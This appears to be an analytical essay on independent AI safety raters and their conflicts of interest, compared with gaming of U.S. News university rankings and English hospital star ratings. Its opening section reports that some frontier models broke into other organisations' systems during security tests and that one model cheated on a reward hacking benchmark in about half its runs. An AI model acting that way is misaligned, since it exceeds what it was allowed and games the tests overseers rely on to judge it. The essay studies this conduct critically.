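### What a model test cannot reach

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, are also the two companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. These results are consistent because FAR.AI measured whether an outsider could get harmful help from a model, while in the break-ins the models acted on their own. A good filter on harmful requests does little to stop a model from acting on its own.

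AI Safety Index reviewers gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI the same D+ in Existential Safety, the domain closest to this problem, according to Forkast, a news site. FAR.AI's test did not measure that domain.

Model tests also can't show who has the authority to stop a release, whether employees can safely report a problem, or whether a company will keep its safeguards when a competitor moves ahead. A company could switch off a filter the day after the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders need secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and assess its practices. Companies would have to grant that access, whereas a rater can test a released model much as any customer would use it.

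Testing a model before release also requires the company's permission. One person interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Raters who score only released models avoid some of that pressure, but only if they don't depend on the developers in other ways.

### Who the testers work for

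Gray Swan depends on AI developers for business. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in the Bosnian edition of Forbes, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as users of Gray Swan's security services. The company raised $40 million from investors in May 2026. It describes its evaluations as independent and has published an independence policy.

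Gray Swan was evidently willing to publish results that embarrass its own customers. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs on the reward hacking test, and Google had the worst result of all.

Its link with OpenAI is closer. Kolter, who is still Gray Swan's chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay OpenAI's releases, according to Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026). OpenAI's models came first in two of the three rows of the table above. There is no evidence that Gray Swan favoured them, and the people attacking models in the contest didn't know which ones were OpenAI's. But Gray Swan's own researchers write the benchmark tests, and outsiders can't check for bias in the items that are kept private to stop developers from training on them.

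Gray Swan introduced 12 of its 17 benchmarks together with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips. Nvidia gained no obvious advantage, since its Nemotron model came last in both prompt injection and the November contest. But Gray Swan sells software that protects models from attack, so a bad result for an unprotected model helps advertise its products. On 2 December it added prompt injection results for a version of the same Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan had apparently hardened itself. The same update credited Meta on the reward hacking benchmark, which suggests Meta contributed to it.

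Test results can also appear in the documents that other raters grade. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and its work appears in 11 recent system cards. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index rely on system cards, so a developer that pays for an evaluation may also improve its grade on the index. This isn't gaming if the evaluation is sound, but the developer decides which tests to buy and may be able to choose which results to include.

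Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and with "support", possibly financial, from 24 other organisations. The partners, all named in its announcement, include AI21 and Naver, which build models, as well as Gray Swan and Scale AI. They helped decide what the index would measure by identifying the harms of most concern. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched a separate index of cyber defence with Nvidia, IBM and two other companies, using some benchmarks that the partners contributed. Companies that build models know which risks their customers worry about, but they may also prefer tests that their own models pass.

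Vals, another testing company, takes payment directly from the developers whose models it tests, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT. The comparison is weak because a company with 25 employees could depend heavily on one large developer's fees, whereas the College Board doesn't depend on any single student's.

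FAR.AI has the fewest visible ties. It calls itself independent, but neither *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* nor the press release names who paid for the work. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, used to work at Google DeepMind, whose model did badly. He also sits on the board of METR, which also tests developers' models.

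## University rankings in the United States

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American universities since 1983, and the universities supply many of the figures it uses. AI scorecards are barely three years old, so there is little evidence of how developers will respond to them over time. Universities have had four decades to learn how to raise their rank, and court cases and research have exposed many of their methods.

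### How U.S. News builds a rank

U.S. News scores each university on a set of indicators, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and ranks universities by the total. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, examined the formula for the 2022 edition in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022).

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation and retention rates | 35% |
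| Reputation among administrators at other universities | 20% |
| Spending per student | 10% |
| Class size | 8% |
| Faculty pay | 7% |
| Students' admission test scores | 5% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% |
| Share of faculty who work full-time | 1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% |
| Everything else, including alumni giving | 5% |

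Apart from the reputation survey, the formula used only numbers that universities collected about themselves. Universities had to report some of these to the federal government, published others voluntarily and sent the rest directly to U.S. News. Thaddeus considered U.S. News's checks on them cursory.

Even the reputation survey is not fully independent of the rankings. A college president can't know much about hundreds of other institutions and may rely on last year's ranking to fill in the form. A university that rose in the ranking by other means could then receive a higher reputation score as a result.

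### What a rank is worth

The economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith estimated in 2013 that moving up one place in the U.S. News rankings brought a college about 1% more applications. When U.S. News listed colleges alphabetically rather than by rank, the same kind of data had no measurable effect on applications, so applicants were apparently reacting to the rank itself.

For a business school, a high rank could be worth tens of millions of dollars. Moshe Porat was dean of Temple University's Fox School of Business from 1996 to 2018. *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (Chung, 2023), the appeals court's opinion on his fraud conviction, describes how Porat and two colleagues, a professor and the employee who handled the school's data, worked out U.S. News's ranking method and then gave it false figures. They claimed that every student in the online MBA programme had taken the GMAT,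 a standard entrance test, when far fewer had. They also misreported student debt, offers of admission and undergraduate grades. For the part-time MBA, they mixed in data from other programmes to make the students look more experienced.

| Programme | Rank in 2014 | Best rank | Rank after exposure | Students, 2014–15 | Students, 2017–18 | Students, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online MBA | 9 | 1 | 41 | 133 | 336 | 106 |
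| Part-time MBA | 53 | 7 | 41 | 88 | 194 | 117 |

Prosecutors estimated that the additional students paid nearly $40 million in tuition. That estimate attributes the whole increase to the ranking, though some of the students might have come anyway. The later fall is also ambiguous, because the scandal may have deterred applicants more than the school's rank of 41st did. But one former student testified that he chose Temple over another school only because of its top rank, and the professor on Porat's team told him in a 2015 email that first place could bring in more than 100 extra students a year.

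U.S. News did not detect the fraud in the four years that it ranked the online programme first. In January 2018, an article about the school's latest success mentioned the 100% figure for the GMAT. Other administrators at the school knew the figure was false and reported it to U.S. News. Against their advice, Porat went ahead with a champagne toast to celebrate the ranking.

A jury convicted Porat, the former dean of Temple's business school, of fraud in November 2021. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*. Porat argued on appeal that a ranking isn't property and that students had received the education they paid for. The appeals court ruled that he had used false rankings to take their tuition money, which was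 enough for fraud. His case ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025).

### Columbia's figures

Columbia rose from 18th place in 1988 to second in the 2022 edition, tied with Harvard and MIT. No other leading university had climbed as far. To find out why, Thaddeus compared what Columbia had told U.S. News with what it had published elsewhere or reported to the government.

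| Figure | Reported to U.S. News | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Undergraduate classes with 50 students or more | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% | – |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Non-medical faculty who work full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | – |
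| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8–11 | – |

For class size, Thaddeus built a spreadsheet from Columbia's online course directory, which shows how many students enrolled in each class. The directory doesn't show whether any of them were undergraduates, so he couldn't tell which of 939 graduate-level classes to count. He calculated the percentage with all of those classes and then with none of them, and assumed the true figure lay between the two results. He also tried the assumption most favorable to Columbia that he could think of, that undergraduates took every small graduate class and no large ones. The result was 69.1%, still far below Columbia's claim.

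This was harder than it should have been, because Columbia did not publish a Common Data Set, a standard form for releasing university statistics. Only eight of the top 100 universities did not publish one, and three of them, Columbia, Chicago and Rochester, reported the highest shares of small classes in the top 100. The pattern is suspicious, though it doesn't show that Chicago's or Rochester's figures were wrong.

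Columbia conceded two of Thaddeus's points in September 2022. In *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022), it blamed "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for the errors in class size and faculty degrees. It said it had counted too many classes as having under 20 students and too few as having 20 to 29. This may not fully explain the class-size error. By Columbia's new count, 77% of classes in autumn 2021 had under 30 students, so even counting all of those as under 20 would not have produced the 82.5% it originally claimed. But that claim covered earlier terms, and Thaddeus found that classes had been growing.

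The four indicators affected by these discrepancies made up 13% of the ranking. Spending made up another 10%, where the question was how Columbia classified its costs. Columbia told the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. The salaries of its full-time non-medical faculty came to $289 million, about 9% of that.

Columbia's financial statements for the same year listed about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, and $1.2 billion for patient care. The government report had no line for patient care, yet its total was the same. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had reported much of its patient care spending as instruction. The label mattered because U.S. News multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia, so a dollar of instruction counted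 about three times as much as a dollar of research.

Columbia had some reason to count patient care as instruction, because medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients, and the government's form has no category that clearly fits a university whose doctors work in hospitals it doesn't own. But Columbia's doctors handled about 2.3 million patient visits in 2018–19, more than 3,500 for each of its 647 medical students. Yale and Wake Forest appear to have put patient care under another heading that also earned points. New York University, which had a much larger medical business, kept patient care separate from instruction and ranked 29th on this indicator, while Columbia ranked ninth.

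Columbia's graduation rates were accurate, and they mattered most because three of them made up 22.6% of the ranking. Columbia reported that 96% of its undergraduates finished within six years. U.S. News's rules excluded students who had transferred from other colleges, who made up over 30% of those arriving at Columbia in 2020. Only 85% of the transfer students who started in 2012–13 finished within six years. Including them would have lowered the overall rate to 92% and dropped Columbia from sixth to 26th on that measure.

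Most transfer students also received less generous financial aid. A university with limited money would gain more in the ranking by spending it on the students U.S. News counted. Thaddeus suspected this incentive had influenced Columbia but acknowledged he couldn't prove it. Tuition income is another reason to admit many transfer students and give them little aid.

### The fall to 18th and the settlement

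*Provost Mary Boyce’s Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report’s Undergraduate Survey* (2022) announced on 30 June, the day before the deadline, that Columbia would not submit data that year. U.S. News temporarily removed Columbia from the ranking, according to The Harvard Crimson, and then placed it 18th in September.

Columbia's drop of 16 places doesn't measure how much the false figures had raised its rank, because U.S. News had to rank it without its usual submission. BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* notes that colleges in this position usually rank well below what their reputation would suggest. Thaddeus thought the new rank was as meaningless as the old one, and Fortune (2022) quotes him as calling it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was the 18th best university in the country.

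Former students sued, claiming that the false data had persuaded them to enrol and allowed Columbia to overcharge them. Stempel reported for Reuters that Columbia agreed in June 2025 to pay $9 million, subject to a judge's approval. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 22,000 people, and TaxProf Blog (2025), quoting *The New York Times*, put the payment at about $273 each if all of them applied. The $9 million is less than 0.2% of what Columbia spent in 2019–20.

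At Temple, a jury found that the dean had intended to deceive. No court made such a finding about Columbia, and its figures could have come from bad methods that nobody wanted to question. But every discrepancy Thaddeus found favoured Columbia, which would be unlikely if the errors were random. In a second article, Thaddeus (2022) argued that Columbia had also misrepresented programmes beyond its undergraduate ones.

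### Gaming within the rules

Universities can also raise their rank without reporting anything false. U.S. News gave its highest credit for classes with fewer than 20 students, so a class of 19 earned more than a class of 20. Northeastern University's president set out in 1996 to reach the top 100, and the university capped many classes at 19. It rose from 162nd place to 98th in ten years, though it also made expensive improvements such as building dormitories.

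Suppose a department teaches 240 students in ten classes of 24. It caps nine classes at 19, and the remaining 69 students go into the tenth. The share of classes with under 20 students rises from zero to 90%. U.S. News kept its weights for the five size ranges secret, but if they ran evenly from 4 for the smallest classes to 0 for the largest, the department's score would rise from 3 to 3.6. The average student's class would grow from 24 students to about 33:

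(9 × 19² + 69²) / 240 = 33.4

Most students would be slightly better off, because 171 of them would have five fewer classmates. The other 69 would be in a class almost three times as large as before.

Thaddeus suggested using the class size at which half of all enrolments are in smaller classes and half in larger ones, which would be harder to game in this way. At Columbia this was about 40 students, which gives a very different impression from the figure of 82.5% of classes having fewer than 20.

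Columbia apparently didn't arrange its teaching around the threshold. It capped most classes in its core curriculum at 23 students. By its corrected figures, 17% of its undergraduate classes in autumn 2021 had 20 to 24 students. Lower caps would have let it truthfully report many more small classes, but it would have needed more teachers or some much larger classes.

Selectivity was cheaper to improve. A university that makes 2,000 offers to 10,000 applicants accepts 20% of them. If it advertises widely, waives its application fee and attracts another 10,000 applicants it does not intend to admit, it accepts 10%. The teaching does not change, and the extra applicants have wasted their time. The acceptance rate made up little more than 1% of the U.S. News score by the time the company dropped it in 2018, but universities still had a reason to seek applications they would reject, because applicants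 and newspapers also treat a low rate as a sign of prestige.

U.S. News scored law schools on the share of graduates who had work about nine months after leaving, and for years it gave credit for almost any job. Law schools found that they could raise this share by hiring their own unemployed graduates as research assistants or office staff for a few weeks around the date of the count. The figure would be accurate, but an applicant would reasonably take it to mean that other employers wanted the school's graduates.

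### Law schools under a ranking

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder applied the idea of reactivity to rankings and studied how a magazine had gained so much influence over law schools. "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007) drew on interviews with deans, professors and administrators. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) drew on more than 200 interviews, some with students, and on observation and statistics.

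They identified two main mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Two law schools may be almost identical, but U.S. News has to put one above the other. This difference in rank starts as noise but creates a real difference between the schools, because better applicants choose the higher one, other law professors remember its rank when they fill in the reputation survey, and its university may give it more money.

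The other is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into amounts of one thing. A school that trains lawyers for small local practices and a school that trains future professors have different aims, but a single scale ranks one below the other. The dean of the lower-ranked school then has a reason to imitate the other school and to neglect anything that doesn't affect the score.

The interviews suggested that these pressures changed how schools spent money as well as what they reported. Schools moved scholarships from students who needed them to students with high test scores, and mailed glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates for the employment figures instead of advising students.

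Some schools also moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, because U.S. News counted only full-time students. U.S. News began counting part-time students too around 2009. Schools could still admit applicants with weaker scores a year later as transfers, whose scores did not count.

In a 2009 article, Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools couldn't shield themselves from rankings by decoupling, as many organisations do with other outside demands. Deans who despised the ranking still had to explain every drop in rank to students, alumni and their university's president, so the ranking affected their daily decisions.

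Interviews are good evidence of how staff understood their choices, but they can't show how often each kind of gaming happened or what schools would have done without a ranking. Deans may also blame the ranking for decisions they would have made anyway. Merit scholarships, for example, help a school compete for students even without a ranking.

### What rankings did for applicants

Before national rankings, applicants without well-informed relatives or teachers had few ways to compare universities in distant states. Rankings gave everyone the same rough guide for the price of a magazine. They could also expose weaknesses that a prospectus would leave out, such as a high dropout rate or poor results in the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. A school that responded by giving students more support would have improved, even if it only wanted a higher rank.

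Rankings also led universities to publish more data about themselves. U.S. News is one of the three organisations that coordinate the Common Data Set, a form that Columbia had not published, which made its figures difficult to check. Because of the scandal, Columbia began to publish two Common Data Sets.

Thaddeus accepts that applicants need information but thinks a ranking gives them the wrong kind. An engineering student who chooses the 46th university over the 47th for its smaller classes may never take a small class, because these are often advanced courses in the arts and humanities. He recommends government websites that compare universities on one subject at a time. That would avoid the false precision of a single number, but Luca and Smith's results suggest that many applicants ignore data unless someone turns them into a rank. A single rank is useful to hurried readers, which also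 gives universities a reason to game it.

### What U.S. News changed

Yale Law School, which U.S. News had ranked first every year, stopped supplying data in November 2022. Harvard Law School followed the same day, and dozens of others over the next few months. Harvard Medical School did the same in January 2023, and other medical schools followed.

Yale complained that U.S. News gave little credit for graduates on public-interest fellowships funded by the law school. Discounting school-funded jobs had reduced the incentive for schools to hire their own graduates just to improve their employment figures, but it also penalised a school that paid a graduate to spend a year defending poor clients.

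U.S. News continued to rank the law schools that withdrew, using data that their accreditor, the American Bar Association, requires them to publish. In its May 2023 ranking, it stopped counting spending per student and cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40% of the score to 25%. It raised the weight of employment from 14% to 33% and set that of bar exam results at 25%. It also gave full credit for long-term, full-time fellowships funded by schools.

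That September, U.S. News removed five indicators from its undergraduate ranking, including class size and faculty degrees, the two figures that Columbia had admitted getting wrong. It also relied more on government data.

No known study compares how much gaming there was before and after these changes, but some methods clearly stopped working. A university gains nothing in the undergraduate ranking by capping a class at 19 if U.S. News no longer counts class sizes, although it's also not rewarded anymore for making classes genuinely smaller. Law schools can't earn points by spending more or by describing other costs as spending on students.

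Other incentives grew stronger, because employment now counts for more than twice as much in law school rankings and school-funded fellowships count in full again. Funding fellowships is at least an expensive way to raise the employment rate, since a year's full-time salary costs far more than a few weeks of office work. The fellowships also give graduates real jobs.

Public records also solve only part of the problem. Columbia's $3.1 billion for instruction came from a report to the federal government, and its graduation rates matched federal data exactly. Using these records stops a university from giving U.S. News and the government different figures, as Columbia had done with its part-time faculty, but the university can still classify its costs favourably or give less help to students who don't appear in the figures.

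### Universities that pay the ranker

QS, a British company that publishes a world university ranking, also sells consulting services to universities it ranks. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether QS's clients rose faster in the ranking than other universities. He studied Russian universities because they must publish their large procurement contracts.

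Chirikov's study covered 28 Russian universities in the QS ranking from 2016 to 2021 and their contracts with QS from 2013 to 2020. Twenty-two of them spent $2,857,880 on these contracts, an average of about $130,000 each. He compared changes in the universities' QS positions with their results in the rival Times Higher Education ranking and with Russian national statistics, to see whether they had also improved by other measures.

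Inside Higher Ed reported that universities with frequent contracts rose about 140 places more than he estimated they would have without them. This was a difference of 0.75 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Their scores for teachers per student rose by an extra 0.9 standard deviations. That indicator made up 20% of the QS ranking at the time and depended on figures from the universities. QS later reduced its weight to 10%, the figure given in *International university rankings*.

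QS replied that it tells universities in its consulting contracts that the work has no direct relation to their position in any ranking. It also said that the staff who compile the ranking must follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Neither point explains why QS's clients rose so much faster.

Favouritism is one possible explanation, but QS's advisers may instead have taught universities to count their teachers in the way that earned the most points, without anyone at QS altering a score. SaferAI's high rating of the framework it had helped G42 write could likewise reflect either favouritism or advice on how to score well. Ambition could also explain some of the rise, since the Russian government was paying selected universities to climb international rankings, and the most ambitious ones probably bought more advice. With only 28 universities, a few unusual cases could also have a large effect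 on the estimate.

U.S. News and Times Higher Education take advertising from universities and hold events for them, so they have conflicts of interest too. Chirikov thought QS was more exposed to such conflicts because more of its income came from the universities it ranked, while the other two also sold subscriptions to the public.

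## Star ratings of English hospitals, 2001 to 2005

From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each of its hospitals in England zero to three stars every year. A chief executive could lose their job over a bad rating. The hospitals had only one powerful rater, whereas a university that dislikes its place in U.S. News can point to another ranking.

Organisations called trusts run the hospitals and ambulance services of England's National Health Service (NHS), which is tax-funded and mostly free for patients. The Department of Health published the first star ratings for hospital trusts in 2001 and added ambulance trusts in 2002. Two inspectorates later took over the ratings, first the Commission for Health Improvement and then the Healthcare Commission. The ratings eventually covered about 600 organisations.

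### How a trust earned its stars

Each rating combined about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered most. For hospitals, these were mainly about waiting times. In March 2001 no patient was supposed to have waited more than 18 months for a non-emergency admission. The government cut that limit by three months a year and planned to reach six months by the end of 2005. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes.

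*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes the penalties for ambulance trusts in the final year. A trust that reached between 65% and 74% of category A calls in time got two penalty points. A trust below 65% got six, which meant zero stars however well it did on everything else.

In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospital trusts with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 *The Sun*, a newspaper with a circulation of over three million, named the chief executives of nine zero-star hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with few stars said the rating made recruiting harder, so a bad rating may have made some hospitals worse.

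Ministers publicly praised trusts with three stars, the top rating, and gave them "earned autonomy", which meant less central control and the freedom to keep certain surpluses.

### Ambulances that arrived just in time

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming under these targets from inspectors, auditors, surveys and a parliamentary committee. The strongest evidence concerned ambulances. Inspectors visiting one ambulance service found that staff had "corrected" response times from over eight minutes to under eight. The Commission for Health Improvement then analysed the records of every ambulance trust in England and found signs of the same practice in about a third.

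It looked for bunching, an unnatural cluster of results that just meet a threshold. Suppose a trust reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls within eight minutes. To meet the 75% target, its staff change the recorded times of 50 calls from between eight and nine minutes to eight minutes or less.

| Response time | True number of calls | Recorded number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 minutes | 490 | 490 |
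| 6 to 7 minutes | 110 | 110 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 100 | 150 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 90 | 40 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 80 | 80 |
| Over 10 minutes | 130 | 130 |
| Share within 8 minutes | 70% | 75% |

An auditor who sees only the recorded numbers can still estimate how many response times staff changed. The bands on either side, 110 and 80, suggest that the count should fall by about ten a minute, to 100 and then 90. The records instead show 50 calls too many just before eight minutes and 50 too few just after. Universities that cap classes at 19 leave a similar pattern, with many classes of 19 and few of 20.

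The inspectorate's own test was more precise. For each trust with a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectorate fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used that trend to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases the inspectorate judged significant, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would normally produce. The test probably exaggerated some breaks, because the minute used to fit the trend would include any altered calls.

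Bunching can have causes other than altered records. One trust had spikes at every minute because its staff recorded many of the times to the nearest minute. Crews might also hurry most when they are about to miss the target, which would produce some bunching. But the inspectors had already found altered times at one service, so falsified records are a likely explanation for the sharpest spikes elsewhere.

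The test can also miss gaming. Trusts decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening (category A), and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. If the trust in the example had downgraded 67 of its slowest calls to a less urgent category, it would have reached 700 of the remaining 933 in time, or 75%, and the numbers around eight minutes would have looked normal. Staff at many trusts alleged such reclassification, but the inspectorate found hard evidence of it only once.

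Staff also alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. This would have improved the average without falsifying any data, but rural patients would have waited longer.

### The four-hour limit

Emergency departments could use several methods to meet their target, and the evidence for most of them is weaker. The Commission for Health Improvement reported that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, but Bevan and Hood don't estimate how many hospitals did this. Ambulances waiting outside couldn't answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of a death after a delay.

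In March 2003 the government measured emergency departments' performance over a single week. In surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, doctors reported that hospitals had widely brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week. Patients who arrived then did wait less, but the results overstated how well departments performed in a normal week. The surveys are reasonable evidence that doctors saw these tactics, though they can't show how much the tactics changed the figures.

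Inspectors also found that one trust put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet the requirement that patients get a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission.

Researchers also found a peak at around four hours in the time patients spent in emergency departments, though it was much smaller than the ambulance spikes. This peak is harder to interpret because a record may be accurate even if the target prompted a doctor to admit someone after three hours and 50 minutes. The decision may have been rushed, or the patient may have waited for hours for no good reason until staff acted to meet the target.

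Another way to look for such effects is to simulate how A&E departments would perform under normal working and compare this with their actual results, as Pidd and Gunal (2009) did in *Understanding target-driven action in A&E performance using simulation*. Such comparisons depend on how well the model represents normal working.

Patient surveys suggest that the official figures overstated performance. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited or start counting earlier than the hospital did, but this is less likely to explain why the two measures improved at different rates. The survey figure rose by eight points in two years, from 69%, while the official figure rose by roughly twice as much over a similar period. The improvement was probably real but smaller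 than the government reported.

### Altered waiting lists

In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some cases involved junior staff following incorrect procedures, while others looked deliberate. Five cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Three of the trusts had been adjusting their lists for about three years or more, so they must have started before star ratings existed.

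The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. These checks are better evidence of how common the problem was because the auditors didn't wait for a scandal before looking. But 41 trusts are a small sample, and auditors can miss a well-hidden change.

The most serious harm occurred at a major hospital that met its waiting target for new eye patients without falsifying figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff recorded on incident forms that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The parliamentary committee that reported the case thought the true number was probably higher. The case is strong evidence of harm at one hospital, but it doesn't show how many others did the same.

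### Whether performance improved

Ambulance services became much faster, even after allowing for the altered times. In 2000–01, the year before star ratings covered them, three of 32 English trusts met the eight-minute target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Bevan and Hamblin report the inspectorate's estimate that the largest corrections to response times had improved a trust's figure by at most 6%, compared with overall improvements of up to 20% since 1999. That estimate doesn't cover reclassified calls or differences in when trusts started the clock. Hamblin worked for the Healthcare Commission, one of the bodies that published the ratings.

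Wales set its ambulances the same eight-minute target as England but did not publish star ratings. When its service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too. Response times for less urgent calls did not count toward the English star ratings. English trusts made almost no progress at reaching these calls within eight minutes, and only one reached 75% of them in that time in any year.

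*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had no star ratings. Both countries had followed broadly the same health policy until 1999, when the UK government handed control of health care in Scotland to the Scottish authorities. The study used samples of hospital records from 1997 to 2004, leaving out the year of the handover. It subtracted the change in Scotland's waiting times from the change in England's, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out.

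| Patients ranked by length of wait | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Shortest 10% (upper limit) | 1 day longer |
| Middle patient | No clear change |
| Longest 25% (lower limit) | 11 days shorter |
| Longest 10% (lower limit) | 55 days shorter |
| Average of all patients | 13 days shorter |

The longest waits fell most, as the government intended. English hospitals also admitted about 11% more non-emergency patients than they would have if they had followed the Scottish trend. Patients did not bunch just below the maximum wait, probably because the limit fell every year. A hospital that left patients waiting 14 months to meet a 15-month limit would have struggled when the limit fell to 12.

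But hospitals also took patients off their lists without treating them. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its patients whose waits would exceed the limit unless they were treated within three months. A hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients per quarter than one under light pressure. It also removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more, so their waiting time stopped counting.

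Some of those patients may have died, recovered or gone elsewhere, and a hospital under pressure has good reason to remove such names from its list. The researchers concluded that the removals probably did no harm overall, because death rates did not rise. But they measured deaths mainly among patients whom hospitals had treated. They acknowledge that someone removed from a list might never have received hospital treatment, and their measures would not have captured what happened to that person.

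An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), used three sources of data and reached a similar result. The share of patients waiting over six months fell by about 20% relative to Scotland, and the share waiting over a year by about 60%. Scotland had no star ratings, but its published figures were evidently misleading. The paper found that they left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose treatment had low clinical priority. In December 2002 this excluded 28% of the people waiting. Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month guarantee, but would have missed it under England's counting rules.

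These comparisons can't show which part of the English policy worked, because England introduced stricter targets, published each hospital's results and threatened managers' jobs at about the same time. It also spent more on health care, although the findings held when the researchers adjusted for spending.

Some evidence suggests that publication alone can have an effect. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Hospitals whose results were made public made more effort to improve than those that received them privately or not at all. Poor results did not reduce their number of patients, but managers apparently worried about their hospitals' reputations. It is unclear how much the threat of dismissal added in England.

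### The search for harm in emergency departments

Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined whether the four-hour limit led hospitals to put less effort into care that the target didn't measure, or to make their waiting times look better than they were. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006, they found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted.

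This seriously challenges the critics, since Bevan and Hood relied mostly on inspections and surveys that found problems at particular places. A study of every trust is much better evidence of what happened on average, but serious harm at a few hospitals may not be visible in an average. The data can also leave out the patients who were harmed. A patient kept in an ambulance outside, for example, might not appear in an emergency department's records at all. Both accounts could therefore be correct, because most hospitals could have become faster without obvious harm while some cheated.

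Later research also supported the four-hour limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) examined how the limit changed emergency doctors' decisions and concluded that it had saved lives.

### The two assumptions behind the targets

Bevan and Hood argued that a government that manages by targets relies on two assumptions. The first is that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. They divided measures into "dials", which are reliable, and "tin openers", which only suggest where to investigate. Waiting times are closer to dials, while crude death rates are tin openers, because hospitals that accept sicker patients will have more deaths. There were no usable data for much of what hospitals do.

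This assumption did not hold for the star ratings. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A three-star trust could have a very bad clinical service, and a zero-star trust could have an excellent one. Bevan and Hood point out that the unusually high death rate in children's heart surgery at Bristol in the 1990s, one of the NHS's worst scandals, would not have lowered the hospital's star rating.

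The comparison with Scotland supports a weaker version of the assumption, that hospitals could improve the measured part without sacrificing the rest. Propper and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, from an average of about 16%. This difference cannot be credited to the waiting targets, because English hospitals under more pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates. The safest conclusion is that the targets did not noticeably increase deaths among treated patients.

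The second assumption is that gaming will stay rare enough not to matter. This could hold because most managers are honest and stay honest under pressure, or because reliable measures cover so much of the work that there is little left to neglect. Bevan and Hood divided managers and staff into four groups:

- "Saints" report their own failures. One London trust twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
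- "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures, but don't manipulate the figures either.
- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity.
- "Rational maniacs" don't share those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

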